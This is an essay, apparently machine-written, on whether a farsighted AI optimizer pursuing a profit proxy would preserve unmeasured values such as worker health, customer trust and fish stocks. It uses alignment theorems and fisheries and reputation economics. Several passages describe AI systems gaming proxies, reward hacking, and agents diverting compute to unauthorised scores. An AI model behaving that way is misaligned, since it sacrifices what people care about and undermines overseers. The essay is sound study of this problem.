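# Whether farsighted AI optimizers would preserve worker health, customer trust and natural resources

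## Measured goals, omitted attributes and the argument from the long run

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. A standing problem in the field is that people can rarely write down everything they want, so they give an AI system a simpler goal that they can measure, such as profit for a company or watch time for a video site. This measured goal is called a proxy, and anything people care about that it does not measure is an omitted attribute. A common worry is that a capable optimizer will sacrifice omitted attributes, since money and effort spent on them are not available for the proxy. The argument from the long run is a reply to this worry. It holds that healthy workers, trusting customers and living fish stocks all bring in profit later on, so an optimizer with a long enough view might protect them without being told to.

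A fishing company with four boats and a packing plant, which sells frozen fish under its own label, might hand its planning to an AI system with the goal of maximizing profit. The company's accounts record profit but not the health of the crews and packers, shoppers' trust in the label, the number of fish left in the bay or the number of seabirds that drown in the nets. The AI system could raise this quarter's profit by lengthening shifts, selling cheap fish under the name of an expensive one, or catching so many fish that few remain to breed. All of these would probably cost the company money later, but the seabird deaths never would.

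Companies and AI developers have ordinary reasons for using proxies. According to the position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), the outcomes that matter for well-being arrive late and are hard to observe at scale, so developers train models on plentiful, immediate signals such as engagement instead. Similarly, the fishing company can count profit every month, but a packer's ruined back may take ten years to show.

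In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Gabor Pinter (2026) calls the distinction between proxy and true objectives standard in the alignment literature. Pinter cites a short mathematical model by two Berkeley researchers, which is the most precise statement of the concern about the gap between the two.

### A model in which omitted attributes fall to their minimum

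*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world as a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that people care about. People's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. A state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the constraint function $C$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute $i$ also has a lower bound $b_i$.

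The AI system receives a proxy utility function $\tilde{U}$, which depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes, where $J < L$, and strictly increases with each of them. The system then moves the world through feasible states, and proxy utility approaches the highest value the constraint allows. Nothing else about the optimizer matters, so it may be a neural network or a committee.

Theorem 1 of the paper is that if this process settles on a final state $s^*$, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. Suppose some omitted attribute $k$ were still above its bound in $s^*$. Lowering it by a small amount $\varepsilon$ would leave proxy utility unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on $k$. It would also reduce $C$, which increases in every attribute, and so leave some slack. That slack would allow a small increase $\delta$ in an attribute $j$ that the proxy does measure. The new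 state would be feasible and have higher proxy utility than $s^*$, so the process could not have settled on $s^*$.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. To represent the limits on users' attention and screen space, the example requires the squares of the four values to add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

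Suppose the platform starts with a plain chronological feed, at 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement quality, 7 for diversity and 7 for well-being. The squares add up to 100 and utility is 16. As the optimizer shifts resources toward revenue and engagement quality, utility rises to a peak of 20, when all four attributes stand at 5. Because revenue and engagement quality can still rise, the optimizer continues until each is about 7.07 and the other two are at zero. Utility is then about 14.1, below the starting point. (Zero is the natural floor in this example because the square of a number rises with the number only when the number is positive.) Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy and found the same eventual loss.

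The horizontal axis of their graph shows iterations of the optimizer. The model's time variable measures how far optimization has gone rather than calendar time. The model doesn't include fish breeding, workers recovering from injuries or customers remembering past purchases between steps. The proxy scores each state separately and doesn't add up results over the years. The theorem's "in the limit" therefore refers to very hard optimization, and the mathematics doesn't represent an optimizer that looks thirty years ahead.

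### The assumption that does the work

The proof depends on the step where lowering the omitted attribute creates slack. That step needs $C$ to increase in every attribute, so each unit of health, trust or fish must use something up and contribute nothing. A summary of the paper in the Alignment Newsletter describes the constraint as a fixed, finite resource, something like money, that raises each attribute from its minimum. Rohin Shah, who edits the newsletter, comments there that the AI system will extract whatever resources were supporting a forgotten attribute and apply them elsewhere. That is a fair description of the theorem, and it fits some attributes well. For example, a net that spares seabirds costs money, which the company gets back by using the old net.

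An attribute competes with the proxy if having more of it lowers the proxy, and complements the proxy if having more of it raises the proxy. The model assumes that every omitted attribute competes. That assumption fits the packers badly, because economists would call their health an input to production as well as a cost. In the company, one attribute can both compete and complement at different dates. For example, a rest day for the packers lowers this week's output but raises output over the next several years.

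The theorem fails without this assumption. Let $h$ be the packers' health on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose the most profit the plant can sustain is $h(12 - h)$. At $h = 0$ nobody can work and profit is zero. Profit peaks at 36 when $h = 6$ and falls to 20 at full health, because the last few points of health require short shifts and expensive equipment. An optimizer that maximizes only profit settles at $h = 6$. The proof fails at that point because lowering health slightly reduces the profit the plant can sustain.

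A weaker result still holds. Wherever the optimizer settles, no omitted attribute can be above its floor if cutting it slightly would free resources for the proxy. So the optimizer cuts each attribute until further cuts no longer help the proxy, which may happen at the floor or well above it, depending on what the attribute produces. People would presumably like the packers' health to be nearer 10 than 6, but nothing in the revised model would raise it above 6.

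More recent models often keep the original structure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an AI agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, only some of which the evaluation covers. The agent has partly absorbed its designer's aims, so it gives an unmeasured quality the weight $(1-\lambda)w$, where $w$ is the weight the designer would give it and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives. Measured qualities get an extra term from the evaluation's own rewards. Unmeasured qualities therefore tend to receive too little effort, though not always the minimum. Wang and Huang present this as an application of a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to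 measure. But each quality in the model depends only on the effort spent on it, so accuracy this month has no effect on user satisfaction next month.

Economists have long been able to relax this assumption. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that in models with several tasks, effort on one task can raise the marginal cost of effort on another, making the two tasks substitutes, or lower it, making them complements.

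In Pinter's model, AI agents value their firm's profit and also a score from some unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without doing the intended work. When agents divert computing capacity to the score, firms want fewer workers, because labour and useful AI services are complements in production. Wages fall, each remaining unit of useful AI work becomes more profitable, and agents therefore divert less capacity than they otherwise would. This restraint is only partial, and it weakens if diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss that reduces profits more than scores. It works through current prices and doesn't require agents to be farsighted. A model with separate, competing attributes would miss this restraint because it leaves out the complementarity.

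### When the minimum is actually harmful

Reaching the lower bounds need not be a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that it "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem gives a condition under which low enough bounds do lead to disaster. The condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the set of states that satisfy $C(s) \le 0$ and have utility of at least $u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy ends with utility at or below any given $u$, however low, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. The converse also holds, so without compactness there is no such guarantee.

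The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), finds this condition too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because of the proviso about lower bounds. Neth's example has two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can go below zero, with the constraint $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. True utility is $x + y$ and the proxy is $x$ alone. The optimizer ends at $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, with utility about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at $x = y = 3$, with utility 6, but a slight gain if it started at $x = y = 2$, with utility 4. The gain is possible even though compactness holds, because beauty cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage.

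Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. If utility can never go below some number, the set of states with at least that much utility is the whole region that the constraint allows, which extends downward without limit and so is not compact. Neth applies an S-shaped curve to utility in the same example, which keeps it between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. Compactness now fails, yet proxy optimization leads to the same corner as before. The condition therefore seems wrong to depend on whether utility has a lower bound.

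Neth's preferred replacement is Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Actual Balance and Theorem 1 together imply that enough proxy optimization leaves people worse off than they were at the start. The condition requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, with no assumption about how low utility can go, and it is easy to apply. For example, there are fish in the bay now, and most people nearby would reject any world in which the company did very well and the bay was empty.

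Actual Balance improves on compactness, and Neth is right that it is the more natural condition. But it only concerns how bad it would be for the omitted attributes to reach their minimum. The claim that the optimizer drives them there still depends on Theorem 1, and Neth's restatement of the proof keeps the assumption of a strictly increasing cost function. If living fish are worth more to the optimizer than an empty bay, Actual Balance can hold without the loss following.

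Even if a long view leads an optimizer to give every useful attribute some weight in its plans, that may not solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people care about and differ from human values only in the rates at which they trade one attribute for another. The frontier of the feasible region is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. The paper proves that if the region is bounded and some point on the frontier has human value $\eta$ or less, then there is such a proxy whose optimization leaves expected human value at or below $\eta$.

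Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that runs a restaurant and has accurate data on both meals served and customer satisfaction. Some goals rise with both numbers, yet the best way to achieve them within the budget is to cook as many cheap meals as possible and let satisfaction fall to zero. The theorem proves that such bad proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues say, doesn't estimate how often training would produce one. A profit maximizer also doesn't fit their definition exactly, since profit need not rise with every additional unit of health. For the fishing company, the result shows only that the weight future profit puts on the packers' health could be positive and still far too small.

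### Retention now and retention later

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, both from outside the optimizer. People could forbid the AI system to change the omitted attributes, or replace the proxy at regular intervals as conditions change. The argument from the long run relies instead on instrumental preservation, in which the optimizer protects an omitted attribute only because doing so raises the proxy later.

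A debate between two alignment researchers contains a compact version of the argument. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, had described a gradual loss of control in which optimization for easily measured goals comes to steer society. In that story, companies use profit as the measure of the value they deliver, and over time more of the profit comes from manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Christiano expected organizations with measurable goals to outcompete the rest, because such goals are easier to pursue.

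Richard Ngo objected that this holds only where success depends on people who watch the metrics. Where success depends on actual conditions, a crude metric is a handicap. Ngo argued that a business that maximizes revenue growth is more likely to fail than one that maximizes sustainable growth, and that a business that chases short-term customer retention loses its customers over the long term. Ngo gave no data for either claim, but the mechanism is familiar. The fishing company can keep this month's shoppers with a false label and a discount, then lose them for good when a newspaper tests the fish. Ngo allowed that if politicians who look only at measurable results decide whether a company succeeds, the company that produces those results will win.

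Christiano's reply accepted much of this and turned it around. Earning more money, gaining users and surviving over the long term are easily measured goals too, and firms make good use of the fact that these goals connect smoothly to their short-term versions. A company can check its ten-year profit in the same ledger as its quarterly profit. (Whether AI systems that learn goals over short periods would pursue similar goals over longer ones is a separate question about training. Christiano finds it plausible but regards it as an open empirical matter.)

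The two positions are compatible because they make different comparisons. Ngo compares a short-term proxy with a long-term one and points out that maximizing the first can wreck the second. Christiano compares the long-term proxy with what people want, which still differ. A company that maximizes profit over thirty years will probably stop lying about its fish if buyers are likely to find out, but it has no more reason than before to change its nets to protect seabirds. So the long view helps with attributes that affect the measured goal, and how reassuring that is depends on how many there are and how strongly they affect it.

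### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case that a farsighted optimizer would preserve what people care about needs five premises.

1. The attribute raises later values of the proxy. This is most plausible for a stock, a quantity that persists over time and that someone can build up or run down, such as a fish population, a reputation or a person's health. Fish that stay in the bay breed, and next year's catch comes from them. The seabirds are a stock as well, but they add nothing to the company's profit in any year, so for them the argument ends here.

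2. The objective counts those later values enough. Two things decide this. The objective horizon is how far ahead results still count in what the optimizer maximizes, and the discount rate is the yearly rate at which it marks down later gains relative to present ones. At a discount rate of 5 percent, $100 of profit twenty years away counts for about $38 today; at 20 percent it counts for less than $3. If later catches count for too little, the best plan may be liquidation: running the stock down to nothing because the proceeds are worth more to the optimizer than the stock's future yield. (How much it keeps otherwise depends largely on how the stock's growth compares with the discount rate.) None of this is the same as planning ability, which is how far ahead the optimizer can foresee and carry out a plan, whatever its objective counts. An AI system could predict the collapse of the bay to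 the month and cause it anyway, because its objective ends with the financial year.

3. The optimizer itself collects the later values. Rested packers may take their good health to a rival plant, and another company's boats may catch the fish that this one spared. The optimizer may also be gone, if the firm fails or a new system replaces it. The effective discount rate allows for that by adding to the discount rate the yearly chance that the optimizer will not be there to collect. With a discount rate of 5 percent and a 10 percent chance each year of losing the fishing licence, the effective rate is 15 percent, and the $100 in twenty years shrinks to about $6.

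4. No cheaper route gives the same return. Profit depends on shoppers buying the fish, and honest labels are one way to get them to buy. A convincing but false certificate might do as well for less money. Healthy packers lose their value to the company on the day a machine can pack fish at lower cost.

5. What the optimizer preserves covers enough of what people care about. In the earlier example profit peaked with the packers' health at 6 out of 10, and an optimizer with perfect foresight and endless patience would hold it there. It would also keep the bay stocked for the sake of the catch, with no regard for anyone who likes to swim among the fish.

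The first four premises apply to each attribute separately, so the same AI system could look after the bay for decades while wearing out the packers. If any of the four fails completely for an attribute, preserving that attribute uses resources without serving the optimizer's goal, and the proof of Theorem 1 applies to it again, however far ahead the optimizer plans.

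## How much of a resource stock a patient optimizer keeps

The second premise of the argument is that later values of the proxy count enough. Economists can quantify "enough" for fish, because they have studied since the 1950s how many fish a profit-seeking owner would leave in the water. The answer depends largely on how fast the fish multiply compared with how fast invested money grows. To isolate the effect of patience, suppose that the fishing company has the bay to itself and expects to keep it, and that its AI system knows the stock's size and growth exactly and maximizes only the value of the catch.

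### The harvesting rule

Let $k$ be the quantity of fish in the bay and $G(k)$ the amount by which the stock would grow in a year if nobody fished. If the company catches $h$ a year, the stock changes at the rate

$$\dot{k} = G(k) - h.$$

A catch of $G(k)$ holds the stock steady. Growth is small both when there are few fish to breed and when the bay is full and the fish compete for food. The largest catch the company could take every year therefore comes from a stock in between. Fisheries managers call this catch the maximum sustainable yield.

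Suppose for now that fish sell at a fixed price and cost nothing to catch. The company can take one more unit of fish today, sell it and earn a yearly return of $d$ on the money, where $d$ is its discount rate. Alternatively, it can leave that unit in the water, where it raises the stock's yearly growth by $G'(k)$, the slope of the growth curve. If $G'(k)$ is larger than $d$, the fish are the better investment and the company leaves them alone. If $G'(k)$ is smaller, the company gains by catching them. At the best steady stock the two returns are equal:

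$$G'(k) = d.$$

The full problem has the same solution. The company wants to maximize the present value of all its catches,

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-d t}\, h(t)\,\mathrm{d}t,$$

where $e^{-dt}$ marks down a catch that is $t$ years away. Replacing $h$ with $G(k) - \dot{k}$ and integrating the $\dot{k}$ term by parts turns this into

$$k(0) + \int_0^\infty e^{-d t}\,\bigl[\,G(k) - d\,k\,\bigr]\,\mathrm{d}t.$$

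The first term is what the company would get by selling every fish today. The bracket is its yearly gain from keeping some of them, which is the growth of the stock minus the interest the company would have earned by selling those fish. The best stock maximizes the bracket, so $G'(k) - d = 0$ there. If $G(k)$ is less than $d\,k$ for every positive stock, growth never covers the lost interest, and the best plan is to sell every fish today.

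### Patience in a worked example

Suppose $G(k) = 0.5k(1 - k/100)$. The bay can then hold at most 100 units of fish, and a very small stock grows by about 50 percent a year. The slope of $G$ is $0.5 - 0.01k$, which equals $d$ when $k = 50 - 100d$.

With no discounting, the company keeps 50 units, the stock that gives the maximum sustainable yield of 12.5 units a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, it keeps 45 units and catches about 12.4 a year. At 25 percent, it keeps 25 and catches about 9.4. At 50 percent or more, it liquidates the stock.

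Comparing present values shows why a less patient company would want fewer fish. An income that continues forever is worth the yearly amount divided by the discount rate. Suppose the stock starts at 45 and the discount rate is 25 percent. Holding the stock there is worth $12.375/0.25 = 49.5$, and selling everything is worth 45. Fishing down to 25 at once and holding there is worth $20 + 9.375/0.25 = 57.5$, more than either alternative. At a discount rate of 60 percent, holding the stock at 45 is worth only about 21, less than half of what the company would get by selling everything.

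So patience prevents collapse in this example, and the company doesn't need much of it. At a 5 percent discount rate, the company keeps only five fewer units of fish than it would with perfect patience. The risk of losing the fishing licence raises its effective discount rate to 15 percent, but it still keeps 35 units.

This result depends on the fast growth of the fish, however. For any curve of the form $G(k) = rk(1 - k/K)$, where $r$ is the growth rate of a very small stock and $K$ is the most the bay can hold, the company keeps

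$$k = \frac{K}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d}{r}\right).$$

The share of the stock a company keeps depends only on the ratio of the discount rate to the growth rate. If the fish could grow by just 10 percent a year, a company with a 5 percent discount rate would keep 25 units instead of 45, and the same licence risk would lead it to liquidate the stock.

Suppose that people also value living fish, perhaps because they like to swim among them, and that each unit in the water is worth 0.2 units of catch a year to them. The best stock for people then satisfies $G'(k) + 0.2 = d$. With $d$ at 5 percent, that stock is 65, while the company still keeps 45. Moving from 45 to 65 would reduce the yearly catch by 1 unit and forgo another 1 unit a year in interest on the 20 units left unsold. People would gain the equivalent of 4 units a year from the additional living fish.

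More patience doesn't close this gap, because it only increases the weight on future catches, and the company's objective leaves out the value of fish that nobody catches. With no discounting, the company keeps 50, while the best stock for people rises to 70. The company would choose 65 only at a discount rate of minus 15 percent, which would mean valuing next year's fish above this year's.

Resource economists call part of this missing value "existence value", the worth people place on a species existing. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, expect private owners to give it very little weight because the benefit goes to the public. They note that a manager acting for society can easily add it to the harvesting rule, which then limits fishing even if scarce fish cost no more to catch than plentiful ones.

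### Costs that rise as fish become scarce

Boats usually have to search longer when fish are scarce, so each fish costs more in fuel and wages. Let $p$ be the price of a unit of fish and $c(k)$ the cost of catching it, which falls as the stock grows. The rule, which Colin Clark and Gordon Munro published in 1975, becomes

$$G'(k) + \frac{-c'(k)\,G(k)}{p - c(k)} = d.$$

The numerator of the new term is the company's yearly saving from leaving one more unit of fish in the water, since a denser stock makes fish cheaper to catch. The denominator is the profit the company gives up by not catching that unit. Their ratio is therefore a rate of return, like $G'(k)$, and it gives the company a second reason to leave fish in the water.

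In the example, suppose a unit sells for 1 and costs $20/k$ to catch. The cost is then a fifth of the price when the bay is full, and equals the price when the stock falls to 20. The table compares the stock the company would keep with the stock that is best for people, who again value each living unit at 0.2 a year and discount at the same rate.

| Discount rate | Company, no fishing costs | People, no fishing costs | Company, with costs | People, with costs |
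|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| 5% | 45 | 65 | 57 | 76 |
| 25% | 25 | 45 | 46 | 63 |
| 50% | 0 | 20 | 37 | 50 |

With these costs, the company keeps more than 50 units at any discount rate below about 17 percent. It also never liquidates the stock, because even a company that cared only about today would stop fishing at 20 units, when the next fish would cost more to catch than it would sell for. Munro and Sumaila trace this point to the economist Anthony Scott, who in 1955 described a sole owner with an infinite discount rate.

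Fishing costs protect the fish even if the company has no foresight, but the protection weakens as costs fall. If better sonar halved the cost of catching fish, the stock at which fishing stops paying would fall from 20 to 10. For some species, the effect is already weak. Small open-water fish that swim in dense schools can cost about as much to catch when few are left as when there are many, so a low stock does little to discourage fishing. Costs also barely change the gap between the company and people, which stays at 19 or 20 units for a patient owner.

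### Clark's case for profitable extinction

In a 1962 study of the Pacific halibut fishery, the economists James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner concluded that a private owner would never fish a stock below the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield, however high the owner's discount rate. The first version of the example is a counterexample, since the company keeps 45 units at 5 percent. Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, made this point in 1971. In two 1973 papers, one in *Science* and one in the *Journal of Political Economy*, he argued that an owner could even profit from driving a species to extinction.

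Clark wrote in *Science* that a corporate owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation". The passage is about a single owner with secure property rights, and it is relevant here because such an owner has no competitors but still discounts future profits. University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), a press release about later work, reprints the passage but describes the danger as one that arises when fishers compete with one another.

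Under Clark's condition, for fishing a stock to extinction to be optimal, the last fish must be worth more than it costs to catch ($p > c(0)$), and the discount rate must be more than $2r$, twice the growth rate of a very small stock. If costs don't depend on the stock, a rate above $r$ is enough.

The factor of two comes from the two returns on the left side of the rule. The first, $G'(k)$, never exceeds $r$. The second doesn't either, provided that catching even the last fish is profitable and that the cost per fish falls more and more slowly as the stock grows. Under those conditions, a 1 percent larger stock raises the profit on each fish by at most 1 percent, and the yearly catch is never more than a fraction $r$ of the stock. A fish left in the water therefore returns at most $2r$, and an owner who can earn more than that elsewhere will catch them all.

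Clark's main case was the blue whale, which breeds slowly. Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources* simulates that case and sets the whales' maximum reproductive potential at about 10 percent a year, which puts Clark's threshold for the discount rate at 20 percent. Few companies discount at that rate, but one with a discount rate of 10 percent and a 12 percent yearly chance of losing its whaling rights would have an effective rate of about 22 percent. Clark's other condition, that catching the last whales is profitable, is harder to meet because those whales are expensive to find. Clark's paper was a mathematical exercise and didn't study what whaling companies did.

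Later papers found that the starting stock matters too. In the simple model, the owner can sell any quantity at the same price. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, let the net benefit from the harvest be nonlinear, as it would be if a large catch pushed the price down. Then, even when the discount rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is optimal only if the initial stock is small.

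The argument from the long run is weaker for species that need a minimum population to survive. Cropper's *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (1988) shows that for these species, extinction is optimal from a sufficiently small stock, regardless of the discount rate. If too few fish remain to sustain the population, for example, they will die out whatever a fishing company does, so it may as well sell them. An AI system that took over a badly depleted bay might therefore catch the last of the fish, even though the same system would have preserved a healthy stock.

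### Four fisheries and a dispute about costs

*Economics of overexploitation revisited* (Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn, 2007), the main empirical reply to Clark (1973), estimated the stock that would produce the largest discounted profit in four fisheries: bigeye and yellowfin tuna in the western and central Pacific, and northern tiger prawns and orange roughy in Australia. In all four, even the long-lived, slow-growing orange roughy, this stock was larger than the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield. At the time, about a quarter of the world's fisheries had stocks below the maximum-yield level.

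The cost term explains this result. Once the fish reached the target abundance, boats needed 20 to 30 percent less fishing effort to land the same or a slightly smaller catch, according to a University of Washington release. If the stock shrank instead, profits turned negative long before the fish ran out. Fishing a stock to extinction "would never be profitable", according to the release.

Four fisheries cannot support so strong a conclusion, and Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010) disputed it in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*. They argued that the old fears of extinction under private ownership were "regrettably, not baseless". In a comment on that paper, Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton replied that nobody can presume extinction. They held that the most profitable stock may exceed the maximum-yield stock even when the fish grow very slowly and the discount rate is much larger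 than the growth rate. Sinn (1982) had made a similar point in response to a different model, where slow growth alone led to extinction.

If the cost of catching a unit of fish in the example rises from $20/k$ to $40/k$, a company with a 50 percent discount rate keeps about 56 units, though it would empty the bay if fishing cost nothing. It keeps them because fish are barely worth catching at that stock, and there is no profit in catching them once the stock falls below 40. The high cost does protect the fish, but this protection has little to do with patience and would shrink as better boats made fishing cheaper.

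The dispute over whether extinction can be optimal eventually centered on two exponents in a model where the catch is $h = qE^{\alpha}k^{\beta}$. Here $E$ is fishing effort, $k$ is the fish stock and $q$ is a constant. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much a thin stock reduces the catch, and $\alpha$ measures how much extra effort increases it. According to Munro and Sumaila, Clark showed that if $\alpha + \beta$ is greater than 1, extinction is not optimal at any discount rate. If the sum is 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction optimal.

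If a company catches only what a very small stock $k$ grows each year, its effort per fish is proportional to $k^{(1-\alpha-\beta)/\alpha}$. When $\alpha+\beta > 1$, this effort rises without limit as the stock shrinks, so at some point catching another fish costs more than it sells for. When $\alpha+\beta = 1$, effort per fish stays the same down to the last fish.

In their reply, Grafton and co-authors discussed their model of one of the four fisheries, where the estimated exponents summed to exactly 1. Munro and Sumaila sided with Clark, but it is hard to dispute that, by the critics' own estimates, one of the fisheries meant to show that extinction never pays lies on the border where it can. The more modest finding about stock levels still holds. In these four fisheries, a patient owner would have kept more fish than the usual management target, and extinction was a possibility at the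 edge of the model.

At least one government has since used profit as a conservation target. Australia's fisheries authority requires harvest strategies to aim for the stock size that gives the highest economic yield. By 2010 it had a full model of this kind for the northern prawn fishery, which discounted future revenue.

### The cost of waiting for fish to return

An owner who inherits too few fish has to give up income while the stock recovers. In the simplest model, the best plan is to stop fishing completely until the stock reaches its target, then catch exactly as much as it grows. Fast-growing species can recover quickly. Hilborn told Scientific American's *Fishing for Profits* that many overfished European cod stocks would grow by 50 percent a year if fishing stopped. Recovery can also be very slow. Norway banned fishing for its spring-spawning herring for 20 years after the stock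 collapsed in the early 1970s. Per Sandberg of the country's fisheries directorate later judged the ban a sound investment that took a great deal of patience.

The herring boats and crews could move to other work fairly easily, but that isn't true everywhere. After the 1975 paper appeared, the economist Herbert Mohring wrote to Clark about the chaos a total ban would cause for boats, fishers and processing workers with nowhere else to go. Clark and two co-authors responded in 1979 with a model in which the owner can't resell boats at full value. Since the owner has already paid for the boats, the best plan in most cases is to keep fishing with the ageing fleet and let the stock recover more slowly.

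Munro and Sumaila point out that this model covers boats but assumes that workers can move freely. That assumption matters a good deal for the fishing company. If the packers' lost wages were not a cost to the company, a sufficiently patient AI system that followed the rule might close the bay for a decade, rebuilding the fish stock but leaving the packers without work.

### Giving fishers a lasting stake

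*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) puts the potential value of the world's fisheries at perhaps $1 trillion, or $90 billion a year discounted at 9 percent. Many fisheries are still in poor condition because most fishers can't collect that value by catching less, so the third premise of the argument fails for them. Hilborn said of rebuilding that the people who cut their catch must be the ones who gain when the fish return.

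Catch shares are meant to make the third premise true. Under the most common type, the individual transferable quota, scientists set the year's total catch and each holder has the right to a fixed share of it. Holders can sell that right, and its price should rise when the fishery is healthier. So even a fisher who plans to retire in three years has some reason to care about the catch twenty years from now.

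Costello and colleagues tested whether this prevents collapse. They examined records of 11,135 commercial fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted such quotas by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 percent of its highest recorded catch up to then. By that definition, about 27 percent of the world's fisheries were in collapse in 2003. The rate among the quota fisheries was about half that of the others.

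Before the reforms, the fisheries that later received quotas were heading towards collapse much like the rest. This makes it less likely that the simple comparison misleads because governments gave quotas to fisheries already in better shape. The researchers also matched quota fisheries with similar ones by ecosystem, genus or species. In these comparisons, quota fisheries were about 7 percentage points less likely to be in collapse, and each further year under quotas lowered the probability by another 0.4 to 0.5 points, depending on the match. Collapse in the other fisheries was rising by about 0.5 points a year, so the yearly benefit roughly cancelled the trend. Comparing each fishery with its own past suggested a somewhat larger benefit.

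The paper also includes a simulation in which every fishery adopts quotas in 1970 and only 9 percent are in collapse by 2003. This is by far the weakest of the results, because it assumes that the benefit seen in 121 fisheries, many of them in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia, would carry over to thousands of others under very different governments.

A larger problem with using the study as evidence about long-run incentives is that a quota system both gives fishers a stake in the future and imposes a scientific limit on the total catch. Even fishers with no interest in the future would leave more fish in the water if someone enforced a low enough limit. Matching fisheries by place and species doesn't separate the effects of the stake and the limit. The two may also work together, because holders of lasting shares have less reason to lobby for a higher limit.

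Bromley (2009), an economist at the University of Wisconsin, objected to privatizing fisheries because he saw it as a way for governments to abandon a duty of management they had already neglected. The design of catch shares supports part of this criticism, since a right to 2 percent of the total catch protects few fish unless someone sets the total responsibly.

The study's outcome measure also limits how much it can show about what people want. Costello and colleagues used catches because no worldwide database of fish stocks existed, but catches are an imperfect guide to the number of fish in the water. More importantly, a fishery can avoid collapse with far fewer fish than people want. In the worked example, a bay with 25 units of fish would still yield three quarters of the largest sustainable catch, so the study would not count it as collapsed, although people would want 65 units.

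## Customer trust as an asset that cheating destroys

The fishing company's label is an asset, much like the fish in the bay. Shoppers who trust it pay more for a box of fillets, and the company can either keep that trust or exploit it for short-term profit by filling the boxes with cheaper fish. But catching fish reduces the stock immediately, while swapping them reduces trust only when shoppers find out. How well farsightedness protects trust therefore depends on how easily shoppers can detect the swap, as well as on the company's patience.

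### When honesty pays

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out the basic condition. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. In their model, buyers can't judge quality before they buy, but they talk to one another freely, so a seller who cheats one buyer loses every customer from the next period on. The seller also can't return to the industry under a new name.

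Let $m$ be the yearly margin from honest sales, $M$ the larger margin from selling bad quality at the price of good, and $d$ the discount rate. With profits arriving at the end of each year, honesty is worth $m/d$ and cheating is worth $M/(1+d)$. The seller stays honest if

$$\frac{M}{m} < \frac{1+d}{d}.$$

Suppose a box of fillets sells for 10 and costs 7 to fill with the fish on the label or 4 to fill with a cheap substitute. For each box it sells per year, an honest company earns 3 every year, while a company that cheats earns 6 once and then loses its customers. Cheating doubles the profit for one year, so honesty is more profitable at any discount rate below 100 percent. At 5 percent, the present value of the profits is 60 for honesty and 5.7 for cheating.

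But the condition requires a profit margin on honest sales. If rivals push the price of good fish down to 7, honest sales earn nothing, and even a very patient seller profits more by cheating. Buyers who foresee this will pay only for the lowest quality, so good fish disappears from the shops even though people would have bought it. Klein and Leffler concluded that a promise of quality is credible only if the price stays above the cost of good quality. They traced the idea to Adam Smith, who noticed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because of the metals entrusted to them.

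*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) found that the same premium also repays sellers for what they spent building a reputation. New sellers will want a share of it, and in Klein and Leffler's account, they compete for it by spending on things that would be worthless if customers left, such as brand advertising. This spending uses up the extra profit, but sellers still have a lot to lose by cheating.

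The condition also assumes that a cheating firm can't grow much before buyers notice. With an interest rate of 5 percent, some premium will be high enough to keep sellers honest unless a cheating firm can expand its output by more than 20 times. A packing plant couldn't do that, though a software seller might. Shoppers also have to know which company's fish they bought. If several companies sell under one regional label, each keeps the whole gain from its own cheating and bears only part of the loss, so the third premise of the argument fails.

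### How long buyers take to notice

Shoppers rarely share information as fast as the buyers in this model. Klein and Leffler acknowledge in a footnote that cheating is more profitable if news of it spreads slowly, if people forget, or if uninformed customers keep arriving.

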